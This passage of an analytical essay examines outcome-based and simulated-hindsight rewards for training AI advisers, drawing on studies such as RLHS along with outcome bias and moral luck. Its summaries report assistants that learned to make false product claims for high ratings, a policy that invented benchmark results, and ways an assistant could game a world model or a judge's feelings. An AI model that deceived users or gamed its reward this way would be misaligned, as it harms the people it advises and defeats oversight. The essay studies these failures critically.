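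Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, raise a related objection. The two papers in a pair usually have different aims, so the judge's choice may depend on how an abstract phrases its results or how popular its topic is. In their own version, the reward model is given a research goal and an idea for reaching it, without the results, and predicts one of five levels of citations per year. It predicted the correct level 48% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-5. They then trained a policy on this reward and had three models judge whether each of its ideas was impactful compared with a real idea for the same goal. All three rated the trained policy above the untrained one, but they disagreed about how many of its ideas were impactful, with GPT-5.1 putting the share at 20% and GPT-4.1 at 82%.

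The trained policy's ideas could still include invented results, even though results had been removed from the training data. In one example from Kale and colleagues, the policy's proposal for detecting faked faces includes a claim of state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets, although the method was only an idea. The graders counted the proposal as impactful. The researchers attribute this to its technical detail, and they may be right, but the invented result could also have helped.

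Carrying out research ideas can change how they rank. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) asked 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and some by a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from.

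| Average overall score out of 10 | Before anyone tried the idea | After the project |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas. With only 43 projects, the AI ideas' lower final score could be due to chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model, and newer ones may propose sounder ideas. The gap between the two columns is still a reason to distrust any reward based only on the first.

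It takes less work to check ideas against research that other people have already done. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, had a model propose ideas from literature published before June 2023, then searched the next 30 months of papers for close matches. An idea scored well if it resembled a paper that was highly cited or appeared at a leading conference. Ideas based on retrieved papers scored 2.5 times as high as ideas written from a topic name alone, yet a language model judge rated the two groups almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Within the higher-scoring group, the ideas the judge rated most novel were less likely to match important later work.

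The model's training data ran to December 2023, so it may have included six months of the papers this method treats as future work. An idea also scores zero if nobody pursued it, which Jiang acknowledges could penalise the most original ideas. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that a language model's assessment of an idea matches what researchers later do with it.

### When a question is settled and when a work is received

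A citation count is also an event. Gemini could check whether a paper had passed 100 citations by next July much as it checks who won an election, and the log score would reward honest forecasts of either. Citations are the ground truth for that question, and the judge that Tong and colleagues trained forecasts them with high accuracy. But a developer who treats "more cited" as meaning "better" needs a bridge premise that links citations to quality.

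Treating citations as a sign of a paper's value is often reasonable, because researchers cite work they have found useful, and thousands of them together know more than any one rater. But as Kale and colleagues point out, citations can also reflect popularity, institutional prestige and whatever approaches dominate the field at the time. A paper can also be cited by people who are refuting it. Each citation makes a paper easier to find, so an early lead can grow for reasons that have little to do with the paper's content. When researchers follow one another in this way, their citations are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments.

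Time also affects the two signals differently. Once a court has ruled, waiting another year won't change the answer to a question about that ruling. But a paper that is ahead in citations after one year may be far behind after twenty, and Tong and colleagues mention work that gets little notice at first and becomes influential later. Anyone using citations therefore has to choose a hindsight horizon, or how long to wait before counting them, and the community may never settle on a final judgment.

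A community can also judge only the papers that get written, so citation data can't show whether the ideas researchers passed over were worse. This problem is milder for a forecaster, because a forecast can be checked whether or not the event happens.

### What a moral question would need

The most direct way to apply the forecasting method to the affair would be to ask the policy for the probability that telling the friend was right. Later news would not supply the label y, but a developer could have another model read the story and decide. The log score would then reward the policy for honest estimates of that model's verdict, because a strictly proper score rewards honest estimates of the label, whoever or whatever produced it. If the deciding model condemned every breach of a confidence, a perfectly calibrated policy would give a probability near zero that telling the friend was right.

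It makes more sense to forecast the factual parts, such as whether the friend will still be speaking to the woman in a year if she tells him, or whether he will find out anyway if she doesn't. She will make only one of these choices, so a developer can score only the forecasts about that one. The developer would need many similar cases, because scoring on a single event rewards overconfidence or timidity. The cases must also include both people who spoke and people who kept quiet, and the two groups would have to be comparable. If people mostly speak up when the friendship is already strong, the data will make speaking up look safer than it is. Turtel and colleagues did not face this difficulty, since their policy's forecasts had no effect on the news.

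Even perfect forecasts would not determine how much each outcome should count. When the friendship had a 40% chance of surviving and nothing else counted, the expected value of telling him was −0.2. If the friend's knowing the truth is worth another 0.5, the total becomes +0.3 and the advice changes to telling him, even though the probabilities are the same.

A community's reception of advice is useful here mainly because it contains evaluations. To use it, a developer would first need a public record of advice and of how people received it once they knew more. The developer would then have to pair answers to the same dilemma, to meet the objection from Kale and colleagues, and the answers in each pair would have to come from people who were about equally well known. Dropping near ties, as Tong and colleagues did, would remove many of the questions on which people most want help. The developer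 would also need a reason to think that moral opinion had moved closer to the truth over the period, and not just changed, because using later opinion as the label assumes this in every example.

Finally, people would have to follow the new advice and others would have to see the results to find out how it was actually received, because a judge's prediction can reward advice that only reads well. Si and colleagues could assign research ideas at random because the worst likely result was a failed project, and they paid people by the hour for the work. Random assignment would be harder with moral advice, since few people would let a researcher decide by lot whether they tell a friend about an affair.

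## Asking the judge after a simulated outcome

A developer who cannot wait a year to see how advice turns out can have a model simulate that year, then ask the judge to rate the advice. Liang and colleagues call this Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). In their experiments, small models trained as shopping assistants on immediate ratings learned to make false claims about products, and training with simulated hindsight greatly reduced the harm. But the researchers had fixed each shopper's needs in advance, so the method only had to correct false beliefs about the products. In the affair example, the simulation would also have to determine what counts as a good outcome.

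### Two values for the same advice

Liang and colleagues model a person who talks to an assistant and then acts. When the conversation ends, the world is in some state s and the person is in some state of mind z, which covers both what she believes and how she feels. The state s includes facts she can't see that will affect what happens next, such as whether her friend is the kind of man who would want to know. She then takes a series of actions. Each action a brings a reward r, which also depends on her preferences, θ. The *hindsight value* of what happens over the next N steps is the total:

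U = sum over steps t of γ^t × r(s_t, a_t; θ)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now.

At the end of the conversation, she can only forecast this total. Let EU(s, z) be the total she can expect if the world is in state s and she acts from state of mind z. Liang and colleagues define two averages:

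foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from her own beliefs, b(s | z)

expected hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the world model's beliefs, P(s)

Her state of mind affects EU in both formulas, because her next decision depends on it and advice is meant to influence that decision. The foresight value also depends on which states she thinks are likely, so reassurance alone can raise it.

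In the affair example, the woman thought the friendship was 80% likely to survive, which gave telling her friend a foresight value of 0.6. More reassurance might raise her estimate to 95% and the foresight value to 0.9. But if the world model's estimate is 40%, the expected hindsight value of telling him is −0.2, however much reassurance she gets.

### From advice to reward

Liang and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated shop. A fairly large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. The assistants in training were two much smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. One round with a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution goes like this:

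1. The assistant advises. The customer sees three televisions, sometimes with their prices but never with their features, and asks the assistant about them. The assistant has a list of features, with some entries missing.
2. The customer decides whether to buy one of the three or nothing.
3. The world model generates the result, for example that the television she bought does not have 8K resolution.
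4. The customer judges the service, knowing both the conversation and the result.

For each training comparison, the simulated customer visited two stores and chose the one whose service she preferred. For ordinary RLHF, she chose before learning how her purchases had turned out. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each assistant and kept 1,000 for validation. The rest of the training was standard.

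In one example, none of the three televisions had 8K resolution. The assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them did, and the customer bought the cheaper one, pleased to have saved $465. The assistant trained with hindsight told her that none of them met her requirement, and she bought nothing.

### Why false hopes stop paying

Suppose the world model gives a television a 30% chance of meeting a customer's requirement. She values a suitable set at +1, an unsuitable one at −1 and leaving with nothing at 0. If the assistant has made her 95% sure that the set is suitable, she rates the purchase 0.9 if asked immediately. If she is asked after seeing the simulated result, her rating averages −0.4, however strongly the assistant recommended the set. The assistant would then get a higher average rating by advising her not to buy, because she rates leaving with nothing at 0.

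This can still work when the world model is wrong. If the real chance is 10%, the purchase deserves −0.8, but a reward of −0.4 discourages it too. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant has no incentive to manipulate the world model's errors, because they don't depend on what it tells the customer. But it can still get rewarded for steering people towards whatever the world model overrates. If the world model wrongly gives the set a 70% chance, each sale earns an average reward of +0.4, and training will teach the assistant to recommend a television that usually disappoints. In a shop, a developer can find these errors by checking the product list. A model of how friendships survive bad news probably has many more errors, and they would be much harder to find.

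The argument also requires that the conversation not influence the world model. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. That is easy with a television, which has the same resolution whatever the assistant said about it. But the woman who asks about the affair may repeat the assistant's opening sentence to her friend. The world model needs that sentence in its prompt to distinguish a tactful disclosure from a brutal one. The assistant can then get a higher reward by writing whatever the world model predicts friends will take well, even if real friends would not.

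The judge's standards must not depend on the conversation either, but in RLHS the judge still remembers what the assistant told her. A customer with a fixed need for 8K can't be talked into accepting 4K. But the assistant could tell the woman that if her friend gets angry, his anger only proves how badly he needed to hear the truth. She might then count a simulated year of silence as a success. Liang and colleagues note on their project page that an assistant can manipulate emotions as well as beliefs to earn a better immediate rating. Simulated hindsight corrects her belief about what happened, but it may not undo the assistant's influence on how she feels about it.

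Finally, the judge can only penalise what the simulation reveals. Liang and colleagues distinguish *partial hindsight*, which gives the judge limited information about the result, from *oracle hindsight*, which gives the judge full information. They report a failure of partial hindsight in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three machines definitely had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight told her that only the $950 machine met her requirement, so she bought it. If she had then learned only that it did have adjustable racks, she would not have known that she had paid $180 too much.

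### How far ahead the judge must look

A simulation has to stop somewhere, and the judge sees nothing that would have happened later. Liang and colleagues calculate how much this can matter. If every reward lies between r_min and r_max, two pieces of advice can differ by at most r_max − r_min at each unseen step. The first unseen step has a weight of γ^(N+1), the next γ^(N+2), and so on. Adding up these weights gives the largest possible error in the comparison:

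largest error = γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the developer will accept an error of 0.1. If γ is 0.9, then 0.9^(N+1) must be at most 0.01, which takes 43 steps of hindsight. If γ is 0.99, then 0.99^(N+1) must be at most 0.001, which takes 687 steps. If each step is a week, the simulation has to cover about ten months in the first case and thirteen years in the second.

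Part of this difference arises because an error of 0.1 is a stricter limit when the total reward can be larger. Discounted rewards can add up to 10 when γ is 0.9 and to 100 when it is 0.99. If a developer instead accepts an error of 1% of the maximum, the number of steps needed is still 43 when γ is 0.9 but falls to 458 when it is 0.99, which is still almost nine years.

The choice of γ is also a value judgment. With weekly steps and a γ of 0.9, an outcome a year from now counts less than half a percent as much as the same outcome today. A terrible row this week would therefore outweigh the five years the friend might otherwise spend with someone who deceives him. A developer might pick 0.9 because it makes training easier, without noticing that this is a moral choice.

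Liang and colleagues also show how the error affects a judge who chooses somewhat randomly but prefers better outcomes more often, following the same kind of curve that reward models use. Suppose one piece of advice is better by 0.5 and the judge's choices are as noisy as in the reward model formula. With unlimited hindsight, she would prefer it 62% of the time. With an error of up to 0.1, she would prefer it between 60% and 65% of the time. By lengthening the horizon, a developer can bring her choices as close as they like to those she would make with unlimited hindsight.

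This guarantee covers only what the judge misses when the simulation stops, and assumes everything before that point is correct. Each extra step gives the world model another chance to make a mistake. If it had a 98% chance of getting each week right, it would get 43 weeks in a row right only 42% of the time. Some of those mistakes would be harmless, but a longer simulation still isn't always better. The formula also treats the woman's preferences, θ, as fixed, although a year like this might change them.

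### Results in the simulated shop

The researchers scored each purchase with a formula they call true utility. A customer who buys nothing gets 0, and one who buys an item without the feature she needs gets −1. If the item has the feature, she gets 1, unless she also wanted a low price. In that case, she gets the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price she paid. The dishwasher customer would get 770/950, or 0.81.

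The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| How the researchers trained the assistant | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Simulated hindsight from the assistant's own, smaller world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers gave the first assistant almost perfect ratings, but they would have been much better off buying nothing, which scores 0. If they all bought something and price didn't matter, a utility of −0.71 would mean about six in seven purchases lacked the required feature.

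The assistants trained with hindsight scored 0.18, only slightly better than a customer who never buys. That score is hard to judge because in some scenarios no item was suitable and the best possible score was 0.

The third row matters most for the independence argument. A much weaker world model preserved over 90% of the improvement in utility, as one would expect if the main benefit comes from taking the prediction out of the assistant's control. But the outcome was simple (whether a product had a feature), so the result doesn't show that a weak model would do nearly as well as a stronger one at predicting a friend's reaction.

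The results also depended on the training algorithm. Those above come from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for the last step of RLHF. Liang and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on a fixed set of comparisons. With immediate feedback, PPO left customers significantly worse off than DPO. A likely reason is that PPO lets the assistant find new ways to get high scores from the reward model, so a flaw in the ratings does more harm. Hindsight narrowed the gap between ratings and utility with both algorithms.

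### Real people and imaginary purchases

The researchers then recruited 200 people online to use two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. They told each participant what to look for, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants could ask about the feature and the price, and they received answers the model had generated beforehand. They then decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers next learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which the researchers used to measure regret.

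| Average result | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either one. Their second ratings differed by more than a point. Unlike in the studies of Claude users, the same people rated the same advice twice, so the fall from 3.74 to 2.65 can't come from comparing different people. The experiment also shows that training with simulated customers and results can help real people, at least on a task this simple.

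The study's 200 participants shared ten scenarios. The assistant trained on immediate feedback gave false information in eight of them and the other assistant in none. Ten people who read the same false answer provide less evidence than ten who each had a separate conversation, so the very small p-values that Liang and colleagues report probably overstate how certain the result is. Both assistants were small models, already old by 2026, and a current model might behave differently under the same training.

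Participants who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. If the assistant had wrongly discouraged them from buying a suitable television, they would never have found out.

Liang and colleagues checked separately whether the simulated customer behaved like real ones. Thirty people judged each of ten scenarios, and the model chose the majority's preferred store every time. Its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. The store result is encouraging but imprecise, since a model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of matching all ten.

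The honesty also carried over to other tasks. TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to elicit false answers, and in the version used here the model chooses between one true and one false answer. Assistants trained in the shop with hindsight did better on it than they had before training, while those trained on immediate feedback did worse. For the version of the paper published in 2026, Liang and colleagues added experiments on restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses, and two more benchmarks, HaluEval and TrustLLM. Hindsight training did better there too. It seems to have made the models less likely to assert falsehoods in general, not only about televisions.

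None of these results is evidence about moral judgment. The participants didn't decide that they needed 8K resolution, and they couldn't find out after the purchase that they had been wrong to want it. The utility formula gave the same score to anyone with the same requirement and purchase. Once the facts were known, there was nothing left to disagree about, so the assistant that told the truth also gave the better advice.

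### Simulated people are too easy to please

Moral advice would depend more on the simulated person, and other experiments suggest that language models play ordinary people rather badly. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of one assistant, each with a different simulated user. One simulated user was a language model instructed to act like a person, as in RLHS. Another was the same model after further training on messages real people had sent to chatbots. The researchers then had 283 people compare the assistants.

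The assistant trained with the role-playing model earned higher rewards during training, but people preferred it to the untrained version only 51% of the time, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulator, which had learned from real messages, beat the untrained version 58% of the time. On a separate benchmark, enlarging the realistic simulator produced a better assistant, but using a larger role-playing model did not. The realistic simulator made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. It helped most with open-ended tasks such as creative writing, and advice about a friendship is much closer to those tasks.

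Simulated judges have a similar weakness. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop and compared them with 31 simulated customers. The simulated customers were too cooperative. When the assistant made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas people would push back. They also gave higher ratings, and GPT-5.1 overstated people's overall score by 18% of the scale. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

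If a simulated judge overrated all advice by the same amount, comparisons between answers wouldn't change, but they could if it overrated some advice more than other advice. A simulated friend who hears about the affair, thanks the woman and calmly thinks it over would make blunt advice look safer than it is. Advice to break the news gently would gain less, because a real friend might have taken that fairly well anyway, so the assistant would learn to be too blunt.

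### Running the affair through the simulator

The assistant advises the woman to tell her friend soon and in private. The simulator must now determine whether she does, and the result may depend on how the developer words the question. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six language models on cases in which someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Each model was asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. All the models nearly always answered that reporting was right. They predicted that people would report much less often, especially people close to the offender, but their answers about what they themselves would do followed their answers about what was right.

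In one case, o3-mini was told that someone's best friend was burgling a house, and it answered that reporting the friend was right but that people don't do it. Telling a friend about an affair is a different choice, and loyalty might favour speaking up. Still, the simulated woman might always act on principle if the developer asks the model what it would do in her place, but keep putting it off if the developer asks what people in her position usually do, so the assistant would receive different rewards for the same advice.

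Next, the world model generates the year that follows. A single invented year is as poor a basis for a reward as a single news event. In the more recent *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to list several likely responses to an action, with a probability and predicted results for each. To collect training data, they saved a simulated conversation at one point and replayed the same action from there 50 times. The value of an action is then the average of its predicted results, weighted by probability, as in the woman's own forecast of her year.

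In the researchers' example, a buyer has a 60% chance of accepting $90 and a 90% chance of accepting $80. The expected revenue is $54 at the higher price and $72 at the lower one, so the seller should ask for $80. A model that predicted only the most likely response would predict that the buyer accepts either price, and would recommend $90. In a negotiation test, customers' average utility was 261 when an assistant used the list of responses to choose its actions and 206 when it used a single predicted response. Pham and colleagues used these predictions to guide the assistant's choices during a conversation, but a developer could also show them to a judge during training.

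For the affair, the model might list outcomes in which the friend is grateful, is furious with the woman or refuses to believe her. It could also start again from the same evening and simulate a year in which the woman says nothing. This is an advantage over waiting a real year, which can show the result of only one choice. A judge who sees both versions can notice the harm done by silence, which real users seldom report.

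Language models generated the other people's responses in Pham and colleagues' training data, so the probabilities measure how often those models reacted in a given way. The researchers could calculate results such as revenue, but they asked a language model to judge results such as a partner's trust. They kept the results separate until the assistant had to choose, which makes its trade-offs easier to see, though someone still has to decide how much each result counts.

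In the shop case, the researchers made that decision when they wrote the utility formula. The table shows what would have to replace each fixed part in the affair case.

| Part of the simulation | Television | The affair |
|---|---|---|
| What the user needs | The researchers assigned it | The simulator has to guess how much the woman cares about the friendship, honesty and her own peace of mind |
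| Whose interests count | The customer's | Possibly those of the woman, the friend and the partner |
| What the judge learns | Whether the item has the feature | Whatever the world model includes in its account of the year |
| How results become a score | A formula | The judge's own weighting |

Liang and colleagues recognise that people with different preferences can value the same outcome differently, and suggest building simulations around individual users. That would help with the first row. If the woman told the developer how much the friendship mattered to her, the simulated woman could share that preference. It would not help with the second row, because the friend and the partner are not users and have told the developer nothing. Even a perfect model of the woman's preferences would reproduce any mistake she was already making about what matters.

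The third row is easy to overlook because an account of a year looks like a report of facts, but to choose which facts to include, the world model has to treat some events as more important than others. Suppose it generates a year in which the friend leaves his partner, moves into a small flat, stops speaking to the woman, and tells his sister that he wishes he had known sooner. One account of that year might dwell on the woman's unanswered messages and the birthday she wasn't invited to. Another might describe the flat and the remark to the sister. Both would be accurate, but a judge would probably rate the advice much higher after reading the second.

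The model's moral views might also affect the events it simulates. A model that considers honesty right might simulate a future in which honest people are eventually thanked. The judge would then approve of telling the friend, and the developer might take this as evidence that telling him works out well, when the outcome only reflected the model's own opinion. None of the experiments here tested for this. A developer could check for it by comparing the model's predictions with what happened to real people who had spoken up or kept quiet.

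Testing whether simulated hindsight improves the moral part of the judgment would require a separate experiment. Two assistants could describe the likely consequences equally accurately but give opposite advice, one to tell the friend and the other to wait. Judges would read the same simulated years for both, so any preference between the assistants would have to come from how the judges weighed the outcomes. The developer would still need a reason to think that reading about an invented year had made the judges weigh those outcomes better.

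## What an outcome can show about right and wrong

Outcomes can show how often a kind of advice leads to a given result, but judging whether the advice was right takes a further moral assumption. People judging with hindsight often make the poor assumption that a decision deserves credit or blame for its luck. A developer can remove most of the effect of luck by scoring many cases together, but this doesn't help with very rare harms, effects that arrive too late for anyone to record, or wrongs that leave no trace. Philosophers also disagree about whether any event could be evidence for one moral standard over another.

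### The assumption inside the label

Suppose a developer learns that the friend has stopped speaking to the woman, and marks the advice to tell him as wrong. Written out in full, the reasoning is:

1. The woman told her friend about the affair, and the friendship ended.
2. If she had kept quiet, the friendship would have survived.
3. The year in which it survived would have been better than the year that happened.
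4. An act is wrong if an alternative would have turned out better.
5. So it was wrong to tell him.

The woman can confirm the first step, and a large set of comparable cases could support the second. Nothing that happened during the year can establish the third or the fourth. The third step is a ranking of the outcomes, and the fourth is the claim that this ranking determines what she should have done. Together they form the bridge premise, which is easy to miss in a dataset because the whole argument is recorded only as a 0 in the column for good advice.

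The fourth step leads to strange verdicts when luck affects the outcome. A drunk driver who gets home safely has done nothing wrong by this standard, since taking a taxi would have turned out no better. A man who gives a stranger his seat on a full coach has acted wrongly if the coach crashes and the stranger dies. The obvious fix is to judge an act by its expected outcome instead of its actual one, so that it is wrong if an alternative had better prospects given what the person could have known. This resolves both cases but not a third, in which the friend's partner ends the affair, nobody ever mentions it, and the couple live happily for forty years.

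| Case | Verdict from the actual outcome | Verdict from the expected outcome | Ordinary verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drunk driver gets home safely | Not wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Kind act ends in a freak accident | Wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| Nobody discovers a betrayal | Not wrong | Not wrong, if discovery was unlikely enough | Wrong |

Someone who accepts the ordinary verdict on the betrayal can change the bridge premise in two ways. She can count being deceived as bad for the friend even if he never feels it, which changes the third step, or she can hold that betraying someone is wrong whatever follows, which changes the fourth. Neither change gives a developer anything to observe. A developer who knew about the affair could mark the case down by hand, but the label would then come from the developer's own standard and not from anything observed over the forty years.

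### How people grade decisions once they know the result

Asking people for hindsight judgments doesn't avoid the problem, because many of them let the actual outcome affect their verdict even when they know the exact odds. Baron and Hershey (1988) showed this in five experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. In the best-known case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. Participants rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision twice, once after reading that the operation had succeeded and once after reading that the man had died.

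The decision was the same in both versions, and it was defensible. If survivors live to 70 on average, operating gives the man an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years, compared with 10 years in pain without surgery. The table shows typical results from the first four experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | Decision and rating scale | Rating after a good outcome | Rating after a bad outcome |
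|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Physician chooses the heart operation (−3 to 3) | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 41 | The same (−30 to 30) | 19.9 | 15.7 |
| 3 | 40 | Man takes an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 (−30 to 30) | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| 4 | 29, all of whom said outcomes should not count | Physician chooses the heart operation (−30 to 30) | 18.6 | 15.6 |

Each participant in these experiments saw both versions of a case, separated by other cases. Many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller. In the first experiment, participants rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs and the unsuccessful one higher in 9%.

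In the third experiment, Baron and Hershey told participants to assume that a fair roulette wheel decided the result of each gamble. A loss was therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than a patient's death, which might suggest that the physician had missed something. Participants even judged people by how the option they rejected would have turned out. A man who took the certain $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and only 9.3 if it would have won.

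In the fifth experiment, 111 students each judged an imaginary classmate who chose which deck of cards to draw from for both of them. A red card won them $20 each. In one version, the classmate first drew from a deck with an unknown mix of colours, then switched to an ordinary deck that was half red. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which suggests the unknown deck has few red cards, than after a red one. The classmate who lost both times had therefore made the better second choice. After two wins, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 of 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

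*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. On the scale from −3 to 3, the average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. No group rated the decision without learning the outcome, so the experiment can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

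The two studies differ on whether people think outcomes should count. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their first participants, all students, and seven said no. In the larger sample, most people said yes, with an average answer of about 4.3 on a five-point scale. Only 44 people disagreed, and they still showed the bias, at 1.71 against 0.96. Telling hindsight judges to ignore luck would therefore require many of them to abandon a standard they hold, and the rest might fail to follow the instruction.

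Baron and Hershey allow two good reasons to consider an outcome. First, a judge who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can treat a disaster as a hint that there were warning signs. This reason is weaker when the decision-maker is an AI assistant rather than a surgeon, because the developer can read the whole conversation, though nobody can know everything the model learned in training. Second, outcomes reveal the odds over a series of similar decisions, as repeated draws reveal the mix of cards in an unknown deck. Training on outcomes depends mainly on this second reason.

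### Moral luck

Some philosophers doubt that judging by results is simply an error. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel opened the modern debate with a pair of papers, including Nagel's *Moral luck* (1976). The debate centers on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004, revised 2025) calls the Control Principle, which holds that people can be morally assessed for something only to the extent that it depends on factors under their control. Almost everyone accepts this principle when a woman steps on someone's toes because another person pushed her. But suppose two drivers forget to have their brakes checked, both cars' brakes fail, and only one driver finds a child in the road. Most people blame that driver more, although neither driver controlled where the child was.

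The principle is hard to apply consistently. Judging both drivers only on their carelessness sets aside luck in the result, but Nagel argued that luck also affects the circumstances people face. A man who collaborated with the Nazis might have led a blameless life if his employer had sent him to Argentina in 1929. Luck also shapes character, and the causes of a person's choices lie partly outside that person. Nagel thought that nothing would be left to judge if we discounted all of this, and he suspected that the problem had no solution.

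Williams drew attention to how people feel about results they caused. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own feels something a bystander does not, and we would think less of him if he shrugged it off. Williams also described a partly fictional Gauguin who chooses a life of painting without knowing whether he will succeed. How we judge him will depend on whether he does.

Defenders of the Control Principle reply that outcomes are often evidence of something else, such as the agent's intent. We seldom know how determined a would-be murderer was, and success suggests a serious plan. Experiments by Kneer and Machery, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, support this reply. When people compared two scenarios that differed only in outcome, they tended to blame both agents equally. When each person saw only one scenario, the worse outcome brought more blame,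 nearly all of it because people assumed that the agent had been more negligent. A developer who collects hindsight judgments could therefore show each judge the same advice with a good ending and a bad one side by side.

A developer doesn't have to decide who is right about blame, because a reward is meant to change what the policy does next, and the policy can't control luck. Even someone who blames the unlucky driver more would tell both drivers to get their brakes checked. Similarly, an assistant that Gauguin consulted beforehand could have based its advice only on the odds.

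### Averaging over many cases

The best reply to the charge of outcome bias is that training never depends on one case. Suppose the score for a piece of advice is the sum of two parts:

score = expected value of the advice + luck

If luck is as likely to help as to hurt, and doesn't depend on which advice the assistant gave, its average over N cases shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If a policy recommended the heart operation to 1,000 similar men, about 80 would die, and the number would usually fall between 63 and 97. The developer would learn how risky the operation was from the total, not from any single death. Similarly, if a policy told thousands of drunk people to drive home, some would crash, and if a policy recommended giving up seats, almost no strangers would die as a result.

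Averaging actual outcomes therefore gives something close to the expected outcome, without relying on anyone to be unbiased. It doesn't correct for betrayals that are never discovered. If 10,000 couples stay happy because the deceived partner never finds out, the developer has 10,000 favourable labels, and more data will only make the policy more likely to rate careful deception as acceptable.

### Harms too rare to appear

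Averages also need enough cases to include the harm. If each case has a 1% chance of causing it, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n cases is:

1 − 0.99^n

If a harm has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring in each case, there is still a 37% chance that nobody has seen it after 100 cases. It takes 299 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it takes 2,995 cases. In general, the number of cases needed is about three divided by the probability.

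These figures are optimistic. If people report the harm only half the time, 598 cases are needed instead of 299. Cases that share a cause, such as conversations with drivers on the same icy night, provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Seeing the harm once is also weak evidence of how common it is, because 299 cases would produce at least one instance of it about a quarter of the time even if the true risk were only 1 in 1,000.

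Suppose an assistant tells people who have been drinking that they are fine to drive a short distance. A safe trip saves a taxi fare and scores +1, while a crash scores −1,000. If we exaggerate the risk of a crash to 1%, the expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01, so the advice is terrible. Yet about 60% of batches of 50 trips would contain no crash, and the advice would have a perfect record in those batches. If crashes counted in full, they would outweigh all the safe trips. However, developers often cap extreme rewards to keep training stable, and with a cap of −10 the expected reward becomes 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = +0.89. The policy would then learn to recommend drunk driving, even though every crash in the data was correctly reported.

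For questions about drink-driving, a developer can use road statistics to score each answer on the risk it created, without waiting for crashes. This works because other people have already collected millions of cases. Nobody has comparable figures on how often a disclosed affair leads to violence, for example, and a developer might see no violence in the first few hundred conversations.

### Effects that nobody will ever see

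Some consequences arrive decades or centuries later, too late to be included in any label. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that our inability to foresee such consequences undermines consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on how good its consequences are. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, his argument is that many actions affect which people will exist, so their consequences include everything those people and their descendants do. The consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny part of that total. If the friend leaves his partner and has children with someone else, the woman's disclosure will have helped to replace one line of descendants with another.

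Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, argues against assuming that these distant effects fade away or cancel out. Even helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds and so changes which children they conceive, and the number of people affected grows with each generation. The total of many random effects also tends to move further from zero as their number grows. If each of 100 effects is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total is typically about 8 units from zero, and with 10,000 effects it is about 80. Greaves concludes that nobody can ever be much more than 50% confident that one act will actually turn out better than another.

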